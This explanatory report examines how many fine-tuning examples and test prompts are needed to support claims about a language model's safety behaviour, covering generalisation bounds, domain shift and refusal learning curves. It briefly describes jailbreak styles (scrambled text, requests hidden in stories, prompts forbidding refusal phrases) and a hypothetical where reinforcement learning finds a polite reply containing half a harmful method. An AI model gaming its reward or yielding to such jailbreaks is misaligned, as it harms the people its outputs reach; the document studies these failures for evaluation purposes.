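# How much fine-tuning data is enough to support a claim about model behaviour

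## What is being claimed, and what is being counted?

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. After this stage, the model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. After fine-tuning on questions and answers, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

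Developers use fine-tuning to shape a model's behaviour, and then often say that the model behaves well in general. How strongly the size of the training set supports that claim depends on exactly what the claim means.

### How fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts, where a prompt is the model's input text. Suppose a prompt asks how to secretly read a neighbour's email. A person writes the answer the developer wants, such as a refusal with a one-sentence explanation. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make each successive word of that answer a little more probable after that prompt. The prompt and answer together are one training example.

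Preference training works from judgements of which answer is better. For the same prompt about the neighbour's email, the model produces two answers, one a set of instructions and the other a refusal, and a person marks the refusal as better. Nobody has to write the ideal answer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. Hired contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

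$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A two-point gap between two answers' scores means a predicted preference of about 88% for the higher-scoring one. In the final stage, the model answered prompts from a set of 31,000. Reinforcement learning adjusted its parameters to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model. Later recipes can use much more data. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert describes, uses about a million supervised examples and about a million preference pairs.

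Developers want a model to refuse to help with serious harm, to be truthful, and to accept correction from those with the authority to give it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives one large developer's reasons. Refusals of dangerous requests belong to a small set of hard rules that users cannot override, meant to prevent harms such as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can change, because people need to be able to trust and predict what the model tells them. OpenAI handles correction through a chain of command, in which the model should follow the source with more authority when instructions conflict. If OpenAI instead trained models to choose which instructions to obey by a standard of social good, it would have to set that standard itself.

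OpenAI also admits that no training process can cover every context in real use, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. So how much data it takes to change a model is a separate question from how much evidence it takes to know what the change was.

### Five claims

Roughly from weakest to strongest, a developer may claim that a model

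1. behaves well on prompts like those in the test;
2. behaves well on the prompts that users will send;
3. behaves well in new kinds of situation;
4. behaves well under deliberate pressure, when someone is trying to make it fail;
5. almost never fails.

Test prompts are inputs that the developer keeps out of training and uses to measure the finished model. Other prompts are "like those in the test" if they come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same probability of each prompt. The failure rate is the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour, for a stated source of prompts. If the tester draws prompts at random, their failure rate estimates the rate for the rest of the source, within a margin that depends on the number of prompts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a limited claim of this kind when it reported that Claude Opus 5 kept high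 rates of harmless responses to harmful requests that arrive in a single message. It also reported low over-refusal, meaning that the model seldom refuses harmless requests. Readers need both figures because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests.

Test prompts can differ from what users actually ask. To address this, Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts that real customers had submitted, and they split the data by customer so that nobody had prompts in both the training and test sets. Many safety tests instead use requests that researchers wrote for the purpose. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two such collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with the real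 queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, and the collections may be more similar to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public set of attacks to check them against.

Better similarity scores would not remove the logical difficulty. A model could fail only on a kind of prompt that users send often but the test almost never includes. A test with no failures then puts no limit on the failure rate in use, unless there is a separate reason to think that the test prompts resemble users' prompts.

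New kinds of situation differ from the training data in more than wording. A model that learned from single questions may later be used in a long conversation, or as an agent that runs code and uses other tools on someone's behalf. Prompts from a source that differs from the training source are out-of-distribution. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic usefully discussed single messages, longer conversations and agent tasks separately, but these are all situations that somebody thought to test, and the claim also covers situations that nobody thought to test. OpenAI concedes in a later addition to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

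Trials have to be counted differently in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. An attacker looks for the worst prompt and learns from each refusal what to try next, rather than sampling prompts at random. Kaur therefore counts a hundred probes from one expert, each shaped by the response to the last, as a single trial. Some published claims about behaviour under pressure are also only comparative, so they could be true at almost any failure rate. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests, some from real use and some from human red-teamers.

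"Almost never fails" is a slightly different sort of claim, because it is about how rarely the model fails and could be combined with any of the others. It is the strongest claim on the list when it covers everything above it, but a developer might make it only for prompts like those in the test. Even that narrow version is hard to support. A model that fails on one harmful request in 10,000 will usually show no failures in a test of a few hundred prompts, but will fail about a hundred times in a million such requests.

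### One model, or the method that made it

Any of these claims can be about one finished model, or about the training method or dataset behind it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, drew this distinction for BERT, an older Google language model that features in thousands of research papers. Most of the published results came from a small number of released copies. The findings held for the particular copy (the "artifact"), but it was often unclear whether they also held for the procedure (the architecture, the training data and the rest of the recipe), because repeating the procedure gives a somewhat different model. To address this, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 models that differed only in their starting values and in the order of the data.

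A training run carries out a training method once and produces one model. Each run depends partly on chance through its random seed, a number that fixes such things as the order of the examples. Testing a claim about one finished model requires only access to that model, not knowledge of how the developer made it. But the claim that "fine-tuning on these 1,000 examples makes models refuse" is about every model the method might produce, and a single model is a single observation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) that models trained on the same data can still differ in how often they fail to refuse.

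A released model may also be better than its training method typically produces. Lambert advises teams to run several seeds on their best few settings to get the strongest model they can. That is fine for people who will use the chosen model, provided the developer tests it on prompts that played no part in the choice. But the chosen model makes the method look better than it is, because the discarded runs came from the same method.

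Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A hospital that buys access to a model needs a claim about that model. A developer who plans to reuse the dataset on next year's model needs a claim about the method, as does a researcher who advises others that a thousand examples are enough.

### Five counts

Five numbers are easy to confuse in reports of this kind of work: training examples, test prompts, responses per prompt, training runs and kinds of situation. In *LIMA*, a well-known argument for small datasets, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) give enough detail to tell these numbers apart. They fine-tuned one large model on 1,000 training examples and collected one response to each of 300 test prompts. They used another 50 prompts to choose which stage of the training to keep, so those 50 influenced the final model and cannot count as test prompts.

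Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model refusing a toxic or malicious request, in whole or in part, and only 30 of the 300 test prompts were sensitive, so the 1,000 and the 300 are the wrong numbers to cite for a claim about safety. The model responded safely to 24 of those 30 prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The researchers also tested the model on unfamiliar formats. In a sample of 50 test prompts, 43 resembled some training example in format, so they added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the remaining 7. The model failed on 4 of these 20, compared with 6 of the original 50. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small.

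Responses per prompt need a separate count because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of the prompts. The card does not give the total number of harmful responses, so nobody can calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

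Even the number of training examples can mislead, because many judgements about one prompt are far less useful than the same number spread across different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank up to nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers make 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into the data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the peculiarities of those pairs at the expense of the general pattern.

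The rest of this report uses an invented example. A developer trains a model on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, then tests it once on 500 new prompts and sees no failures.

| Count | Zhou and colleagues | Invented example | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 (13 on safety) | 1,000 | A claim about the method or dataset, which has to state it; the number by itself measures no behaviour |
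| Test prompts | 300 (30 sensitive) | 500 | How often this model fails on prompts like those in the test, and whether it "almost never" does |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 1 | How steadily this model behaves when the same prompt comes again |
| Training runs | 1 for the main results | 1 | Whether the method works, beyond this one model |
| Kinds of situation | Mostly familiar formats; a separate check of 20 unfamiliar prompts | Not stated | Good behaviour on users' prompts, in new situations and under pressure |

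After 500 clean responses, the failure rate might be zero, or just too low to show up in 500 prompts. The developer does not know whether a second run on the same 1,000 examples would do as well, or whether this model would still refuse halfway through a long conversation or a coding task. The test also didn't measure how many harmless requests the model now refuses. It is also unclear whether a rival's model, trained on 10,000 examples and with the same 500 clean responses, would deserve more trust.

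## What does learning theory guarantee from a number of training examples?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to examples will hold on new ones. It offers a way to calculate how much more we should trust the rival model because it was trained on 10,000 examples. For ordinary fine-tuned language models, classical learning theory gives no reason to trust it more, because both training sets are far too small to guarantee anything. The 500 test prompts do provide a guarantee, but it is the same for both models.

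### The bound for a finite set of candidates

Training picks one model $h$ out of all the models it could have produced. Call the set of candidates $H$ and their number $|H|$. Each candidate has a true error $R(h)$, its failure rate over a whole source of prompts, and a training error $\hat{R}(h)$, its failure rate on the $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

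$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the examples are so unrepresentative that the inequality fails (0.05 for 95% confidence). The examples must be independent random draws from the source the claim is about. Developers often choose fine-tuning data by hand, which breaks this condition.

The bound depends on the number of candidate models because training uses the examples to choose among them. For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error understates the true error by $\varepsilon$ or more to $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is under 1%. The risk is greater when there are many candidates. A model that is wrong half the time has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten examples right,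 so among a million such models about a thousand would do so, and training might pick one of them. To account for these lucky fits, the proof adds up the limits for all the candidates, which gives $|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root above.

Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while leaving the original parameters unchanged. If an adapter has one million parameters stored at 16 bits each, there are $2^{16,000,000}$ possible adapters, so $\ln|H|$ is about 11 million. With 1,000 examples, the added term is then about 74. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. The rival's 10,000 examples reduce the term only to about 24. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 would take about 2.2 billion examples. With 1,000 examples, the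 bound can guarantee a gap that small only if training chooses among seven or fewer candidates.

A held-out test avoids the penalty for choosing among many candidates, because the model is already fixed when the tester draws the prompts. With one candidate, $\ln 1 = 0$, and 1,000 test prompts give a term of about 0.039 at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model or the number of training examples. For 500 prompts the term is 0.055, though an exact calculation for a test with no failures gives a much lower limit on the failure rate, about 0.6%. The advantage shrinks if the developer uses the test to choose the model. Comparing 20 versions on the same 1,000 prompts and keeping the best raises the term from 0.039 to 0.055. That increase is modest, but it grows with every round of adjustment against the same prompts.

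### Typical networks and worst cases

Neural networks often work well when trained on far fewer examples than this bound requires. The bound covers every candidate in $H$ at once, including those that memorise the training examples and get every other input wrong, but training need not find such candidates.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, explain why classical theory gives no useful guarantee for large networks. A large network has some parameter settings that fit the training data and get new cases right, and others that fit the same data but get new cases wrong. It can even fit randomly assigned labels, in which case its answers on new cases can only be guesses. A guarantee that depends only on the network and the number of examples must also hold for random labels, so it is too weak to be useful for real ones. In practice,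 though, networks seem to favour solutions that capture real regularities.

This reply is right that a term of 74 doesn't predict that the model will fail, but it gives the developer no number to use instead. The evidence that networks usually generalise comes from testing them, for example from measured learning curves, and is mostly about average performance, whereas a developer who claims that a model almost never fails is making a claim about unusual prompts.

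### Paying for the length of the description

PAC-Bayes theory is an attempt to quantify the preference for sensible solutions. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the $1-\delta$ and "approximately" to the gap.) Before seeing the training data, the theorist assigns each candidate $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, with the probabilities summing to 1. In the bound for a single trained model, $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln|H|$. If all candidates have the same prior probability, the result is the classical bound. A model with a higher prior probability has a smaller penalty.

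A compression bound gives larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. If a fixed coding scheme can describe the trained model in $C$ bits, the penalty is at most $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. For fine-tuning, the description only has to cover the change from the original model, because the original existed before anyone drew the fine-tuning examples. The bound's practical value therefore depends on how few bits are needed to describe a useful change.

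Fine-tuning can work well with surprisingly few adjustable numbers. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only $d$ numbers, which a fixed random projection spread across all of the model's parameters. They defined a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, about 200 numbers were enough to reach that level at judging whether two sentences were paraphrases, a task with some 3,700 training examples. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers, and for a model the researchers pretrained themselves, the intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on. Their bound on the error on new examples adds a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ to the training error, where $n$ is the number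 of training examples, and does not depend on the full parameter count. However, it applies only to models trained in this restricted way, not to ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every parameter independently.

For language models as a whole, compression bounds are newer and looser. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous ones by training a heavily compressed version of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on more than 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their bound guaranteed that the model's top guess for the next token would be wrong at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The same network trained normally predicted unseen text far better, but its bound was vacuous.

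*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) improved on this by counting tokens instead of documents. Using 1.2 trillion tokens, it bounded the error of LLaMA2-7B, whose 7 billion parameters were rounded to 2 bits each, at 47.5%. The 70-billion-parameter version predicts text better but got a worse bound, 58.3%, because its description is ten times as long. The chat versions of the models also had looser bounds. The guarantee covers only newly drawn next tokens that follow contexts already in the data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, a 2025 successor, gives a bound that improves as the model and its training data grow together. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of internal features a model uses, roughly ten thousand,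 rather than on its number of parameters. It bounds Gemma-2B's loss at 13.6 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.4 and 18.0 for random guessing.

The bounds above are all on predicting text. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give the strongest recent result for a fine-tuned model's performance on tasks, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database query tasks whose answers a program can check. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with an ordinary adapter, then trained a second copy of the model to imitate the first by adjusting only 3,984 numbers. The technique for this comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) and can work with as few as one number. They then rounded each number to one of five levels, so that the whole change fitted into 3,400 to 8,000 bits. The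 bound depends only on the length of this final description, so the size of the first model does not loosen it.

At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. These guarantees are useful, but the students had lost 3% to 16% of the accuracy of the models they imitated, and the training sets contained 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts.

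The table applies the same simple formula to several of these cases at 95% confidence, with $\ln|H|$ replaced by the number of bits times $\ln 2$. It assumes 16 bits per parameter except for the student.

| What the data chose | Bits | Examples | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with a million parameters | 16,000,000 | 1,000 | 74 |
| 207 numbers, paraphrase task (Aghajanyan and colleagues) | 3,312 | 3,700 | 0.56 |
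| Mathematics student (Zhu, Alur and Kang) | 7,726 | 456,285 | 0.077 |
| The same student, if it had few examples | 7,726 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Thirteen parameters | 208 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| Nothing (model fixed before the test) | 0 | 1,000 | 0.039 |

So even the best method of 2026 would give the developer with 1,000 examples no guarantee unless the change to the model could be encoded in a few hundred bits. Some choices are that small, such as choosing a prompt while leaving the model unchanged. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives bounds for this case, using a more informative prior to cope with small datasets. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) covers a classifier trained on top of a language model to recognise hate speech. This subject is closer to safety, but a classifier that labels tweets is much simpler than a model that decides how to answer.

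In all the compression results, the guarantee applies only to the compressed model. If a developer computes a bound for the student and then releases the better model it imitated, the bound does not cover the released model.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference training needs a separate calculation, because the comparisons don't directly evaluate the answers the model will produce after training.

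Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out a simple case. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer, and that people choose between answers with the probabilities that InstructGPT's reward model uses. The shortfall is the difference in average true reward between the best possible answers and those of the trained model. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

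$$\text{shortfall} \le C\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ depends mainly on how large the rewards can be, and $\Lambda$ measures how badly the comparisons cover the features of the best answers. Four times as many comparisons halve the shortfall. If coverage is ten times worse, the developer needs a hundred times as many comparisons to make up for it. The researchers also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same $\Lambda$.

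The bound holds for a cautious method, which lowers the scores of answers unlike those in the comparisons. The plain method uses the best-fitting reward model without this adjustment, and it can fail however much data there is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem with four possible answers in which the plain method's average reward stays at least 0.1 below the best possible for every $n$ above 1. In the same problem, the cautious method's shortfall shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

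This could happen with the request for help with reading a neighbour's email. Suppose every comparison sets a polite refusal against a rude one. From a thousand of these, the reward model would learn a good deal about politeness but nothing about partial instructions, since no answer contained any. Reinforcement learning then searches for high-scoring answers, and may find a polite reply that includes half of the method. Ten thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not prevent this, but a few that included partial instructions might. The penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its supervised model is a rough form of caution, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao offer their analysis as a justification for it. However, a cautious method will also avoid the best answer if it is of a kind that nobody compared.

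In their bound, $n$ is the number of rankings, even when a developer splits each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The extra pairs may still improve coverage.

Later work examines whether the comparisons should come from a fixed dataset or from the model as it trains. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses both approaches in terms of coverage. According to a review, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the analysis shows that DPO needs the dataset to cover the possible answers globally, whereas methods that generate fresh answers during training need only partial coverage. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a reason to collect new comparisons during training: answers from a partly trained model are closer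 to those the final model will give. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) continues this line of work and adds a lower bound for learning from fixed data. If a developer wants to reuse last year's comparisons on this year's model, the size of the old dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether it is enough, because the new model may give kinds of answers that the old comparisons never included.

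A linear reward with $d$ features is a generous assumption, and without some such limit there may be no sufficient number of examples. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies a learner that sees some comparisons and must then pick a good answer from a short list. It defines an "alignment dimension", which measures how many preferences can vary independently under the reward functions considered possible. If the dimension is infinite, no finite number of training examples is enough. The proof takes any training set and builds a problem with so many independent preferences that the list will probably contain only pairs about which the training set gives no information. The learner can then do no better than guess at random. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, and learning from any finite number of examples depends on that regularity.

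### When the prompts come from somewhere else

Apart from coverage, everything so far assumes that the model will meet prompts from the same source as its training examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the standard bound for the case where it does not. They deal with classifiers that answer yes or no, which is near enough to "refuses" and "complies". If $\varepsilon_S$ is the error on the training source $S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ the error on the new source $T$, then for every candidate $h$

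$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The middle term is a divergence, defined by how often two candidates disagree on prompts from $S$ and how often they disagree on prompts from $T$. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two frequencies over all pairs of candidates. The last term, $\lambda$, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of errors on the two sources that any single candidate achieves. It is large when no single candidate can do well on both.

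Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model fails on 1% of harmful requests in single messages, half the divergence between single messages and coding tasks is 0.15, and $\lambda$ is 0.02. The bound on its failure rate in coding tasks is the sum of these, 18%. More examples from single messages could at best remove the 1%. The other 17 points depend on the two sources and the set of candidates, so they stay the same however many examples are used. The number of training examples appears in only one term of a closely related bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), which labels that term the "cost of learning from samples".

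Developers can, in principle, estimate the divergence from unlabelled prompts by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The joint error is harder to estimate because it requires correct answers for the new source. For a set of candidates as rich as all possible adapters, the divergence may also be too large for the bound to be useful. For example, two models could both refuse every harmful single message, while during coding tasks one still refuses and the other always complies. They never disagree on the training source and always disagree on the new one, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The reply about typical networks applies here too, since training may never produce the second model, but both models fit the training examples equally well.

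Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, using simple classifiers to judge whether a review was positive. Clothing was the new source, and the training data came from reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The numerical bounds were too loose to use (for books and DVDs the divergence estimate alone was above one half), but they rose and fell much as the measured errors did. The theory also gives a number of labelled examples from the new source above which a learner should ignore data from other sources, even an infinite supply. By this bound, the number is $d/A^2$, where $d$ now measures the richness of the classifiers and $A$ combines the divergence and the joint error. With values close to those of the reviews, it is $1{,}601/0.715^2$, or about 3,130.

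Using labelled test prompts from the new source avoids the divergence. Zhu, Alur and Kang prove that if the developer fixes the model before drawing these prompts, the compression penalty disappears and only the test's sampling error remains, as in an ordinary held-out test. They tested each of their four students on the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's, by as much as 26 points for the mathematics student on general knowledge. For the student trained on 2.5 million database queries, the largest training set of the four, the guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the original model's.

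## How does behaviour change as training examples are added?

Theory doesn't usefully predict how many examples ordinary fine-tuning needs, so developers measure the effect of different amounts. They train copies of the same model on, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, test each copy on the same prompts and plot measured behaviour against the number of training examples. This plot, called a learning curve, can show whether a dataset has already produced most of the change it can on that test. Developers also extend these curves to dataset sizes they haven't tried, which is much less reliable than it looks.

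### The usual formula

Learning curves often roughly follow

$$\text{error} = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and the error is the failure rate on some source of test prompts. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly extra examples remove error, and $a$ sets how much error they can remove. The last term, $c$, is the floor, meaning the error that would remain no matter how many more examples of the same kind the developer added.

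Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b$ is 0.5, the floor is 1%, and a model trained on 1,000 examples fails 5% of the time, which is four points above the floor. Each quadrupling of the data halves that gap, so the model fails 3% of the time after 4,000 examples, 2% after 16,000 and 1.5% after 64,000. (Here $a$ is about 1.26, which would mean an error of 127% after a single example, so the formula doesn't apply to very small $n$.) With both axes on a logarithmic scale, a curve without a floor is a straight line with slope $-b$, while a curve with a floor flattens as $n$ grows.

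The floor depends on the distribution that the test prompts come from, so one model can have a different floor on every test. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They trained a small model to refuse jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past the model's refusals. All the training prompts disguised the request by scrambling its text. The model's failure rate fell from 53% to zero on new requests with this disguise, but only from 90% to 82% on requests hidden inside a story. More scrambled prompts could not lower the first rate any further, and there is little reason to expect them to lower the second much.

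Part of the floor may also be measurement error. Another language model usually judges whether each response is harmful, and it makes mistakes. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) checked their judge against 624 responses that one of them had labelled by hand. The judge wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 safe responses, or 2.3%. If it made that mistake equally often on every kind of safe response, a perfect model would seem to fail 2.3% of the time. Plain refusals are evidently easier to judge, since one of their models later had a measured failure rate of 0.3%, but a floor well below 1% could still consist largely of the judge's errors.

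### Accuracy and format

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the idea, associated with LIMA, that a small number of examples brings out nearly everything a model can do. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models that had no previous fine-tuning on 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until the dataset ran out. The tasks were school mathematics, programming, following instructions and answering questions that need several steps.

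Accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is accuracy and $D$ is the number of examples. If $b$ were 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the accuracy. The relationship was more regular for mathematics, programming and multi-step questions than for following instructions. The curves for different models did not cross, so a model that started out better at a task stayed better. The formula has no floor or ceiling, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The rise must therefore slow eventually, and the fit cannot be used to predict when.

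The researchers also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Format errors, such as leaving out the required intermediate steps, had mostly disappeared after 100 examples. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size. Someone who skimmed the answers after 100 examples could easily have thought training was finished. A model may well learn refusals in a similar way, picking up the wording quickly but taking much longer to learn which requests call for it.

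The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the mathematics test and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. A learning curve based on such preferences would have shown very little of what the model learned from the mathematics examples.

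### A curve for refusals

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a learning curve for safety training. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and fine-tuned copies of it on 600 to 1,800 harmful prompts with safe answers. They then tested each model on 2,000 other prompts from the same source, and measured over-refusal on 500 harmless prompts written to look dangerous.

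The table gives their results, with the number of unsafe responses calculated from the percentages. The last two columns show two curves fitted to the results for illustration, one with no floor and $b = 1.4$, and the other with a floor of 0.6% and $b = 3$.

| Training examples | Unsafe responses (of 2,000) | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal | Curve with no floor | Curve with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
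| 600 | 55 | 2.75% | 11.4% | 2.62% | 2.75% |
| 800 | 37 | 1.85% | 11.4% | 1.75% | 1.51% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.00% | 13.0% | 1.28% | 1.06% |
| 1,200 | 17 | 0.85% | 12.0% | 0.99% | 0.87% |
| 1,400 | 16 | 0.80% | 12.2% | 0.80% | 0.77% |
| 1,600 | 14 | 0.70% | 12.4% | 0.66% | 0.71% |
| 1,800 | 14 | 0.70% | 12.2% | 0.56% | 0.68% |
| 10,000 | not tested | | | 0.05% | 0.60% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the model "essentially converges" above 1,000 examples, and a simple extrapolation seems to support them. Between 600 and 1,200 examples the unsafe rate fell from 2.75% to 0.85%. If there is no floor, the exponent is

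$$b = \frac{\ln(2.75/0.85)}{\ln 2} \approx 1.69$$

Going from 1,200 examples to 1,800 should then multiply the rate by $1.5^{-1.69}$, or about 0.50, which gives 0.43%. The observed rate was 0.70%, so the curve seems to have flattened.

However, the predicted rate of 0.43% is about 9 failures in 2,000 prompts, and the model had 14. The prediction is also uncertain, because it depends on 17 failures at 1,200 examples and 55 at 600. If the counts vary independently, a rough 95% range for the prediction is 0.2% to 0.9%, which includes the observed rate. The difference between the predicted and observed rates is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate has a floor.

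The validation set was large enough to show the early improvement, since a fall from 55 failures to 20 is far too big to be chance, but it was too small to separate the last few points. For 14 failures in 2,000, the 95% interval is about 0.4% to 1.2%, which covers the rates at 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 examples. All the models were tested on the same prompts, which helps a little because a researcher can see which prompts changed. But even if the model with 1,800 examples fixed three of the 17 failures and introduced no new ones, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The sweep also doesn't measure variation between training runs.

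Both fitted curves are plausible because they agree with all seven results to within sampling error. But at 10,000 training examples, one predicts about 1 failure in 2,000 prompts and the other predicts about 12. To find out which is right, a developer would have to train on about 10,000 examples and test again.

Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with a higher learning rate and different tests. They trained the same starting model on 2,400 examples from this source and on the full 19,000. The extra data lowered the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point on each of six safety tests, for example from 8.14% to 7.25% on one set of jailbreak prompts. Under the curve with no floor, the rate would have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier value, so the steep early slope probably does not last, at least on those tests. But for another model, Qwen3.5-9B, the same extra data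 reduced the rate on those jailbreak prompts from 13.36% to 8.84%, and on another set from 6.84% to 2.26%. A dataset size that is enough for one model may therefore not be enough for another.

### From 100 preference pairs to 63,000

The largest training set in that sweep is only three times the size of the smallest. Guan and colleagues covered a much wider range with DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and attacked it with prompts that tell it not to use the usual phrases of refusal. Before training, these attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time. They used two sets of training pairs, an original dataset and a filtered version in which every pair has one safe and one unsafe answer.

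| Preference pairs | Attack success, original data | Attack success, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | |

Both curves are almost flat at the start. A developer who tried 100 pairs and then 200 might have concluded that preference training did not work on this problem, or that it had already had its full effect.

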